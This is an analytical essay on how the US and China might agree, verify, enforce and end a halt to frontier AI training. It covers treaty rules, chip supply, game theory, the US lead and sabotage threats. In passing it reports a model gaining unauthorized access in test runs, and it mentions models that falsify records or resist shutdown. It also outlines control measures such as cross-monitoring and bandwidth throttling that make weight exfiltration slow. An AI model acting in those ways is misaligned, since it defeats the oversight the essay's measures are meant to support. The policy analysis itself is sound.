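The evidence needed for a restart depends on why the halt began. If a single fault caused it, researchers would have to find out how the fault arose, fix it and show that it was gone. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so testers need about that many clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*.

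In July, Anthropic found unauthorized access in about 1 of every 23,500 test runs. Showing that a corrected model had a lower rate would take about 70,000 runs without unauthorized access, and showing that its rate was ten times lower would take about 700,000. Anthropic's July search covered about 140,000 runs within nine days, so either number seems possible within three months. The result would be valid only if reviewers noticed every failure and the model behaved in tests as it does elsewhere.

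Ending a halt prompted by concern about AI development in general would require much broader evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting their restrictions: years of success in solving alignment problems, established agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build the more advanced systems. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Nobody could meet these conditions in three months. The draft also does not specify how many years of success would count or which experts would have to agree, so two governments could argue for years about whether the conditions had been met.

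*AI 2040* has a standard that is easier to test. It justifies operating very capable AI mainly through control, which means keeping the systems where they can do little harm even if their goals are bad. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centers, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious actions, and experts repeatedly try to break the security. Both governments could take part in those attempts and see the results. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

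Network connections would also be slow enough that copying a model's weights out of the building would take decades. If copying a trillion-weight model, which takes up 2 terabytes, had to take 20 years, the data center could send out only about 3 kilobytes a second in total, or roughly 500 words. Larger models would permit faster connections, but a site that served millions of customers would still be hard to run this way.

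### Who would approve it

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, which makes decisions by consensus, so either could block a change to the limits. Even a medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. These rules make a hasty restart unlikely, but they also let either government prolong the halt indefinitely. It might do so because it believes the danger remains, or because it wants to keep its rival from training.

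In *AI 2040*, the two governments settle such questions by bargaining. In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release, which would undermine safety tests done beforehand. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts the same one. When a critic complained about the lack of a procedure, the AI Futures Project said it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea.

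The most important rule would determine what happens when the governments disagree about ending a halt. Either government could prolong the halt indefinitely if ending it required both to agree, and either could end it by refusing to renew if it expired on a fixed date unless both renewed it. The three-month deal would face this problem almost immediately.

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A prepared halt could work the same way, with a short stop that is easy to start and a longer one that needs both governments' consent. The short stop would have to last long enough to produce some evidence, or the governments would be deciding whether to extend it based on little more than the original alarm.

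### Chips that pile up

Unless an agreement prevents it, factories will keep making chips during a halt, and companies will have more chips when they restart than when they stopped. *AI 2040* deliberately allows this. It favors getting more capable AI from more hardware rather than from new methods, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

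Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the main objection. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, the process would therefore speed up by a factor of

5^(number of tenfold increases)

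This gives a speedup of 5², or 25, in 2033 and 5⁴, or about 600, in 2040. Self-improvement that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have built up a stock of published but forbidden methods, and whoever broke the deal could use all of them at once.

By the same arithmetic, a short halt might barely change when self-improvement finishes. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, or 1.5 times in three months. That would speed up self-improvement by about 1.3 times, so a process that would have taken twelve months would take about nine. If it began after a three-month halt, it would finish at almost the same time as if nobody had stopped. The fivefold estimate is speculative, and researchers would still have three extra months to prepare, but the calculation suggests that even a short halt should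 cover new chips.

Scher and colleagues would let the two governments cap yearly production of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Forethought suggests freezing construction of data centers and chip factories while software improves slowly. Software progress would help secret projects more than new data centers would, because software is easier to steal. Forethought still leans toward starting this way, because governments could permit more hardware later, whereas owners would fiercely resist destroying hardware they already had.

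Forethought's argument is persuasive for a halt of many years. A contributor to *AI 2040*, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, also prefers to restrict the supply of chips and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. A three-month halt would not require closing any factories. The agreement could forbid companies to install new chips at the listed sites, and inspectors could check compliance by counting the chips.

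### After a breach

Under the draft treaty, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. That is fast for diplomacy, but by the draft's estimates, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. In five days they could do more than 40 times that much computation.

A government that did not accept the explanation could ask to inspect the site, but an inspection would also require consensus on the council, so the accused government could block it. The accuser could then impose sanctions on its own. If it had credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, it could as a last resort sabotage, seize or bomb the data center. The treaty would oblige other members not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country under attack might not feel bound by that clause. Letting each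 side demand a few inspections that the other could not veto would give the accuser another option before an air strike.

*AI 2040* relies on a threat the two countries set up in advance. The United States puts its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's military, and China puts its own in Canada. American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. If one side cheats, the other stops the messages and destroys the cheater's data centers. Forethought doubts that anyone could detect a violation and act on it fast enough, since a few days might be decisive with so much compute. The cheater could also copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centers, and the other side might hesitate to act because it would then lose its own.

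If one side breaks a halt of a few months, the other will most likely resume training, which takes only hours from a saved checkpoint. That threat is credible and hurts nobody directly, but it also means that one mistaken accusation could end the halt. An agreement could limit the response to the kind of work restarted by the side that broke the halt, and require a joint review before any larger work resumed.

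Governments can also leave openly. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons program despite sanctions.

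Other agreements give some idea of how long a halt might last. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted about three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had been in force for only about two years when the first American president elected after it was signed withdrew from it. A ten-year halt would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

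## Whether each side would gain by keeping a halt

Either government could restart its companies' training within hours, so a halt would last only while both thought they were better off keeping it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when both would think so.

### A game with two governments

Suppose each government can either halt or continue. If both halt, each gets 0. A government that continues alone gains *G* by pulling ahead, but with probability *p* its AI causes a disaster, such as loss of control, that costs each country *D*. On average, continuing alone pays

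*G* − *pD*

so a government does better to keep the halt only if *pD* is larger than *G*.

Let *D* be 100 and *G* be 10. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected gain from continuing alone is 10 − 5 = 5, so a selfish government would break the halt. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 10 − 20 = −10, so it would keep the halt. The two choices are equal at 10%.

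A government that halts alone falls behind, losing *L*, and the disaster can still reach it, so its payoff is −*L* − *pD*. If both continue, neither pulls ahead and each gets −*pD*. If *L* is also 10, Washington's payoffs are as follows, and Beijing's are symmetric.

| Washington | Beijing | Payoff if *p* = 0.05 | Payoff if *p* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halts | Halts | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Halts | 5 | −10 |
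| Halts | Continues | −15 | −30 |
| Continues | Continues | −5 | −20 |

At 5%, Washington does better by continuing whether or not Beijing halts. Beijing reasons the same way, so both continue and get −5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, Washington does better by halting if Beijing halts and continuing if Beijing continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

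How much trust Washington needs depends on the danger. If Beijing halts, Washington gains *pD* − *G* by halting too. If Beijing continues, Washington loses *L* by halting. So halting is the better bet when the chance that Beijing halts is above

*L* / (*L* + *pD* − *G*)

If the chance of disaster is 20%, Washington would have to be 50% sure that Beijing will keep the halt in order to gain by keeping it too. The required confidence rises to 83% if the chance of disaster is 12%, and falls to 20% if it is 50%. Convincing evidence of danger therefore first removes the reason to cheat on a partner who is keeping the halt, then reduces how much trust each side needs.

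The evidence has to convince both governments, though. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing will continue training whatever Washington does, and if Washington knows this, it will continue too. An alert that only the sender believes would not change either side's choice.

### What the game leaves out

The most serious omission is that the same evidence can raise *G* as well as *p*. A model that can do AI research by itself is both more dangerous and more valuable than its predecessors. If a warning raised the risk *p* from 5% to 20% but also raised *G* from 10 to 30, the net gain from continuing alone would be 30 − 20 = 10, twice what it was before the warning. This problem is probably worst for recursive self-improvement. Evidence that a model falsifies records or resists being shut down would make a halt easier to keep, because it raises *p* without raising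 *G* much.

The game also assumes that a second racing country adds no risk. If each country's project had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Washington would get −36 if both continued and −30 if it halted alone, so it would halt even without an agreement. That would strengthen the case for slowing American companies first, which Lifland and colleagues make on other grounds. If the two projects shared methods and a hidden fault, the second would add much less risk.

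Neither country is a single player, either. A company could gain from continuing even when its country would lose, and a president could see the losses from a halt before the next election and the benefits long after it. The 0 for a joint halt also leaves out the losses from idle chips and delayed products. If those losses exceeded 5 for each country, a halt would be worse for both than racing at a 5% risk.

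Finally, the game has only one round. Real governments would decide every day whether to keep the halt, and they could respond to cheating as soon as they noticed it.

### How long a cheat could stay hidden

Suppose that Beijing resumes training if it catches Washington cheating. With a 5% risk of disaster, Washington gets 5 from a cheat that nobody discovers and −5, the payoff when both continue, from one that Beijing catches at once. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating pays on average

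5(1 − *d*) − 5*d* = 5 − 10*d*

which is below zero when *d* is above one half. A slightly better than even chance of early detection could therefore hold the halt together, without sanctions, even between governments that consider the danger small.

A side that secretly kept training during a halt would gain some ground before it was caught. The gain is roughly the time the project stays hidden multiplied by its speed relative to normal development. Tests of disguised training suggest that half speed is a reasonable guess for the disguise alone, and a secret site would also have fewer chips than the companies had before the halt. At half speed, a project hidden for three months would gain a month and a half. If China started six months behind, breaking a three-month halt would seem to bring it little reward, since it would still be four and a half months behind and would have to stay hidden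 for a year to catch up.

Each side may no longer gain by keeping a halt once AI speeds up its own development. Forethought warns that under Plan A, the deal described in *AI 2040*, a secret breach in the 2030s could produce superintelligence within a week, using the chips and methods accumulated by then. Inspectors could not count on finding a project that quickly, and a government that feared such a breach would be tempted to commit one first. This is a reason to halt before AI begins to improve itself, when a few weeks of secret training would still gain a country only a few weeks of progress.

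Plan A's chip tracking would not remove the need for trust between the two countries. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, says the tracking is meant to make the deal "trustless," so that neither country can defect even if it wants to. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Monitoring makes cheating riskier, but it does not change how much either country wants to get ahead.

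### Estimates of the American lead

The size of the American lead in AI affects what each side could gain by cheating and lose by halting alone. Most estimates put the lead at close to six months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave that figure at Harvard in October (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports it as the usual view among Western experts. Sullivan attributed the lead mainly to chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, though smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%.

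These estimates often mix two quantities that the blogger scaling01 (2026) separates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The second is a forecast, and it will be longer than the first if American models have recently improved faster than Chinese ones.

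CAISI, the American government's testing center, measured the backward-looking gap in its evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with an index that combines many tests and gives more credit for hard ones.

| Who | What they compared | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
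| Epoch AI | The best models from each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall and 4 in cybersecurity, going by release dates |
| scaling01 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April release, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months. Supporters of the three-month emergency deal similarly estimate that China is about where the American frontier was six months ago, and 8 to 10 months behind Mythos-class models once they allow for its slower growth in computing power. They guess that if American companies stopped, China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the same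 point. If that guess is right, the United States could halt alone for three months and still be ahead.

Chinese state media describe a much closer race. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. These figures are broadly compatible with an estimate of six months, because a gap of a few points on an easy test can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on mathematics competition problems, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, which developers could not have trained for, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

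Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models internally. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its launch. In a race to automate AI research, these internal models are what matter, and a foreign government knows least about them.

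The gap may also widen soon. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It shortens the backward-looking gap because Chinese developers can learn from American models soon after release. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

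People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Interconnects also doubts that distillation explains how Chinese companies keep up. The evidence does not settle the matter, partly because the companies that know how much they copied have little reason to disclose it.

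If Washington is right that Chinese developers copy American models, an American halt would slow China too, because there would be no newer models to copy. This is one reason supporters of an emergency deal expect China to take 10 to 14 months to catch up. The slowdown would be delayed if American companies kept selling access to their finished models, because Chinese developers could keep collecting answers from them.

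A joint halt that covered post-training would forbid training on answers collected from other models. Inspectors might struggle to enforce this, because a training set of 10,750 examples is tiny and distillation often produces small models. Washington could worry that China was using the halt to catch up through training runs too small to detect, while Beijing could worry that American companies were using their unreleased models to prepare for the restart.

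### Who keeps the lead

A joint halt stops both countries where they are, which favors the country that is ahead. If the halt lasts long enough for a deal to include shared research or new chips, the terms can favor either side. Friedman argued in July 2026 that no such terms would satisfy both. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those concessions would attract Beijing but probably lead Washington to reject the deal. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment." Better verification would not help, because the dispute would be over the terms.

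In the game, this objection is strongest when the risk is low. Without a deal, both countries continue and each gets −*pD*, so each should accept terms under which it loses less than *pD*. Suppose Washington would lose 15 by giving up its lead, Beijing would lose 15 if the lead stayed in place, and any compromise would divide the 15 between them. At a 5% risk, each side would accept a loss of at most 5, or 10 together, so no compromise would work. At a 20% risk, each would accept a loss of up to 20, so either could accept even the other's preferred terms. Friedman is right that a shared fear does not by itself produce a deal, though a large enough one could.

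Some of Plan A's supporters accept part of the objection. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors the plan's openness about research but concedes that the United States would lose much of its lead as a result. Friedman reports that individual members of the AI Futures Project give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

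As far as is publicly known, the AI Futures Project has not replied directly to Friedman, but one of its members answered a related criticism. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China may see no need for a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, but notes that China is ahead in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity generation. China's leaders may doubt that a few months' lead in AI will decide anything. The member replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. If China caught up, its interest might fade, but a deal would become more attractive to Washington.

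That reply explains why one of the two countries would usually want a deal, but both must want it at the same time. The country in the lead will want one only if it fears the technology itself or doubts that its lead will last. The best time for a deal may therefore be during a close race, when neither government is confident of winning. Sullivan thinks the two countries will eventually have to negotiate, but he said in October that China was not yet ready for an agreement on pacing.

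Friedman also doubts that better information would persuade Chinese leaders. They might understand the risk fully and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. A prepared halt of a few weeks fits this approach fairly well. A six-month lead would still be about six months afterward, and no one would have to hand over algorithms, so the governments would have much less to bargain over than under Plan A.

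### Sabotage as the alternative

A government could also try to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. Since every state would expect this, the three argued, none would try to dominate the others. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

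The threat of sabotage could in principle deter a government from continuing, as detection could. With a 5% risk of disaster, continuing alone is worth 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and destroys equipment worth 10 to the target, continuing is worth 5(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, which is negative once *s* is above one third. So a government could deter its rival with a fairly modest chance of success, if the rival believed the threat.

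Critics doubt that the threat would stay under control. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* describes MAIM as a "profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate into war, and calls for a treaty to prevent this. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises a problem with Plan A's arrangement for destroying a cheater's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, and both sides know it. The essay compares the warning signs of runaway AI to a verdict from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. The same objection applies to MAIM, perhaps with more force, because MAIM doesn't require anyone to agree in advance on what would justify an attack.

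Vulnerable data centers may also tempt a country to strike first. Friedman notes that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. Data centers can do neither, so in a crisis or a false alarm, each government might want to attack before it loses its own. The LessWrong essay adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might destroy everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

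Sabotage may not stop a project for long, because copies of a checkpoint can survive the loss of a building. A covert cyberattack might also be hard to tell from an ordinary software fault or the work of runaway AI agents, and a government under attack might have to choose its response before anyone knew the cause.

Threats of sabotage would probably harm a halt most by making inspections harder. To verify a halt, each government needs a list of the other's data centers, which an attacker could also use to choose targets. A country that expected sabotage would want to scatter its chips, put them underground and keep inspectors away, which would make cheating easier to hide.

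An agreement could reduce this conflict by protecting sites that a government declares and opens to inspection, but not secret ones. The fear of sabotage would then give each country a reason to declare its data centers instead of hiding them. In a similar arrangement, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, including the January after they fought in Kargil in 1999.

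## Why no halt arrangement exists yet

Neither government is publicly known to have asked the other to agree to a halt. American officials say China would refuse. Chinese commentators say American safety warnings are a way of holding China back. Outside experts point to export controls, copied models and badly prepared talks. Some of the most quoted explanations are among the weakest by the test used here, which counts an obstacle as a cause if removing it would probably bring a halt closer, and as an excuse if the governments ignore it whenever they want something else.

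### Washington's position

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with China, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes the remark, reasoned that Chinese cooperation could change his mind only if his sole objection was that China would not join.

Nobody has publicly tested which it is. American and Chinese officials met eleven days later, and neither government's account of what they agreed mentions a pause. Bessent may be right that China would refuse, but until anyone has heard China refuse, its expected refusal is an excuse.

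His other remarks suggest a deeper reason, which is his concern about losing the AI race to China. In April he told the Wall Street Journal that if America doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over" (quoted in *MAD problem*). In June he said the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In the same week as the remark about pausing, he told a Breitbart event that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

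Someone who believes this could refuse a halt even if China offered one, because even a small chance of being cheated would seem intolerable. In the game with two governments, if the risk of disaster is 20% and the loss from falling behind rises from 10 to 90, Washington needs to be 90% confident that Beijing will also halt, up from 50%. Fear of losing the race looks like a real cause of the lack of an arrangement, and the claim that China would refuse is mostly an expression of that fear.

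In October, when asked about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, Bessent answered differently, saying, "Well, then they should slow down." Brown (2026) also reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* his view that people at the labs have to accept responsibility, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab goes ahead despite safety concerns.

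AI companies and the US government are each waiting for others to slow down. Anthropic has said it would probably slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Bessent tells worried companies to slow down on their own, but says the United States cannot because of China. The companies cannot check whether Chinese developers have slowed down, so only the US and Chinese governments can resolve this.

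President Trump's objection is broader. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he also vowed to block "globalist regulation." Taken literally, these statements would rule out a halt.

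Trump has been less firmly opposed to AI regulation than the speech suggests. In the same remarks, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that he named no specific rule he would withdraw. In June, after officials saw a threat, his administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market within hours.

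Trump seems to reject standing rules, especially ones that other countries help write. A prepared halt might suit him because it would restrict nothing until its trigger was met. But it would also give Beijing a say in when American companies stop training, which is probably the part this White House would be least willing to accept.

Industry lobbying is another common explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that technology leaders don't want anyone to govern them, and that the administration won their money and support by promising to leave them alone. This explains US policy in 2025 better than in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed a request for tools to slow AI down, but the government has not granted it. Other companies have different interests, though. According to Business Standard,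 Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November, had an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to China and AI.

The administration's refusal to pause is also consistent with its willingness to talk. Bessent told Axios that he wants "safe acceleration." He said the September talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks. A warning line for such events would protect a country that intends to keep developing AI at full speed. The talks are therefore not evidence that the administration is moving toward a halt, though officials could use them to raise one.

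### Beijing's position

China's position is harder to establish. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda or objectives for the dialogue, and that this left Americans to propose most of the possible topics.

The nearest thing to a public position came on August 30 from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, through which Beijing often signals official thinking. The post was titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease." According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it set two terms:

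- The United States had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks.
- All participants had to draw the line between "genuine security threats" and mere technological competition together.

The demand for proof was probably a bargaining position, because officials met three weeks later even though Washington had announced no new rules for its companies. The Center for American Progress argued that American companies already met much of the demand. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. American models also faced tighter restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones, because the administration had exempted Chinese open models from its review framework.

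The difference between threats and competition matters more, because a halt's trigger would have to distinguish the two. The post raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That goes further than anything in the September agreement, which leaves "incident" undefined. Joint testing and regulation would also give Beijing a veto over the definition. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways, so a government that wanted to stall could argue about the wording for years.

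Part of China's reluctance comes from being behind. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, he traces this partly to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers forced China to open ports and give up territory. Officials worry that an AI deal would slow China down or keep it permanently in second place. A halt would have a similar effect while it lasted, so this worry looks like a real cause of the reluctance.

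Chinese scholars who favor cooperation have the same worry. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported incident reporting, crisis communication and red lines on AI in nuclear command. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US," according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### Suspicion of the messenger

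It does not help that the loudest call for a pause came from Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. The company called for a coordinated slowdown on June 4 and released a new frontier model on June 9. The paper concludes that the warning also served to advertise Anthropic's technology to investors.

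Anthropic has also shut China out of its most capable models. It shared Mythos with about 150 organizations in 15 countries to help them find and fix weaknesses in their software. None was Chinese, according to Brookings, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials fear someone could use Mythos as a weapon against their country. To Beijing, Anthropic can appear to be asking others to stop building a weapon that it keeps for itself.

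This suggests that Beijing would be inclined at first to doubt an alert based on an American company's word. It doesn't show that the warning is wrong. A company can gain from saying something true, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what Anthropic's investors thought.

The Fudan analysis also gives three practical reasons why a pause would fail. The first, that there is no agreed way to check compliance, is true. The second is that AI models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, but that is a reason to negotiate before the danger appears and to define the trigger by what a model can do. The third is that thousands of startups and university laboratories work on AI, so no pause could cover everyone. This reason is the weakest, since very few organizations can afford the largest training runs.

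According to the analysis, classified military work is another obstacle, though Americans tend not to mention it. On May 1, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified military networks. Most American officials are not allowed to see that work, so Chinese inspectors would have trouble checking it.

### Chinese support for limits

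China's caution in 2026 is not explained by disbelief in the danger. Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a July speech to AI safety. According to Xiao, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems and said AI should always be "under human control." EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together.

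Xi's phrase commits China to very little, because a government could keep AI under human control by watching its own companies closely, without ever stopping a training run. In Shenzhen, Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged the region to adopt more of it. For the Communist Party, control can also mean political control. In September, China's spy chief warned that AI could contribute to information warfare against the government.

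The party's interest in staying in power could still favor a halt. The Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the party's rule. It thinks Beijing probably trusts its hold over Chinese companies and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under investor pressure. If so, Beijing has a reason to discuss a halt that would bind American companies, even if it would rather not bind its own.

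Bessent believes Chinese officials have also become more worried about their own models. He told Axios that the officials had not realized how powerful the models were, and cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He has an interest in describing the talks as a success, so his reading of Chinese opinion may not be fully reliable.

Outside government, support is broader. In 2024, prominent Chinese computer scientists joined the Venice appeal for tripwires and contingency plans. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to a solution. China's ambassador in Washington said the two countries should "check brakes before setting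 off."

Chinese public advocates of limits on AI mostly want red lines, shared tests and incident channels. Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Chinese support for limits is genuine, but few of these advocates have asked for a joint stop to training, and few of their American counterparts have either.

### The quarrel over chips

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US government closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent them from data centers in other countries. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes two main changes. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify the end users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,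 Thailand and Brazil also need additional licenses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, therefore also helped write the latest restriction on China's AI.

Domestic politics seems to have influenced the timing. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Washington has apparently been willing to delay chip controls to protect its trade truce with China, but there is no sign that it has delayed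 any for AI safety.

In September, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington introduced one anyway, but the presidents still met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new rule and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. So far, the dispute has not stopped the two sides from talking.

A similar dispute over technology exports did not prevent arms control in the Cold War either. The United States and its allies restricted such exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. In 1987 a scandal broke in Washington over a Toshiba subsidiary that had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty that December.

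The comparison is limited because the INF Treaty banned missiles but did not restrict machine tools, whereas AI chips are both what Washington withholds from China and what a halt would switch off. Inspectors would have to count the chips, and a long halt would have to restrict new ones.

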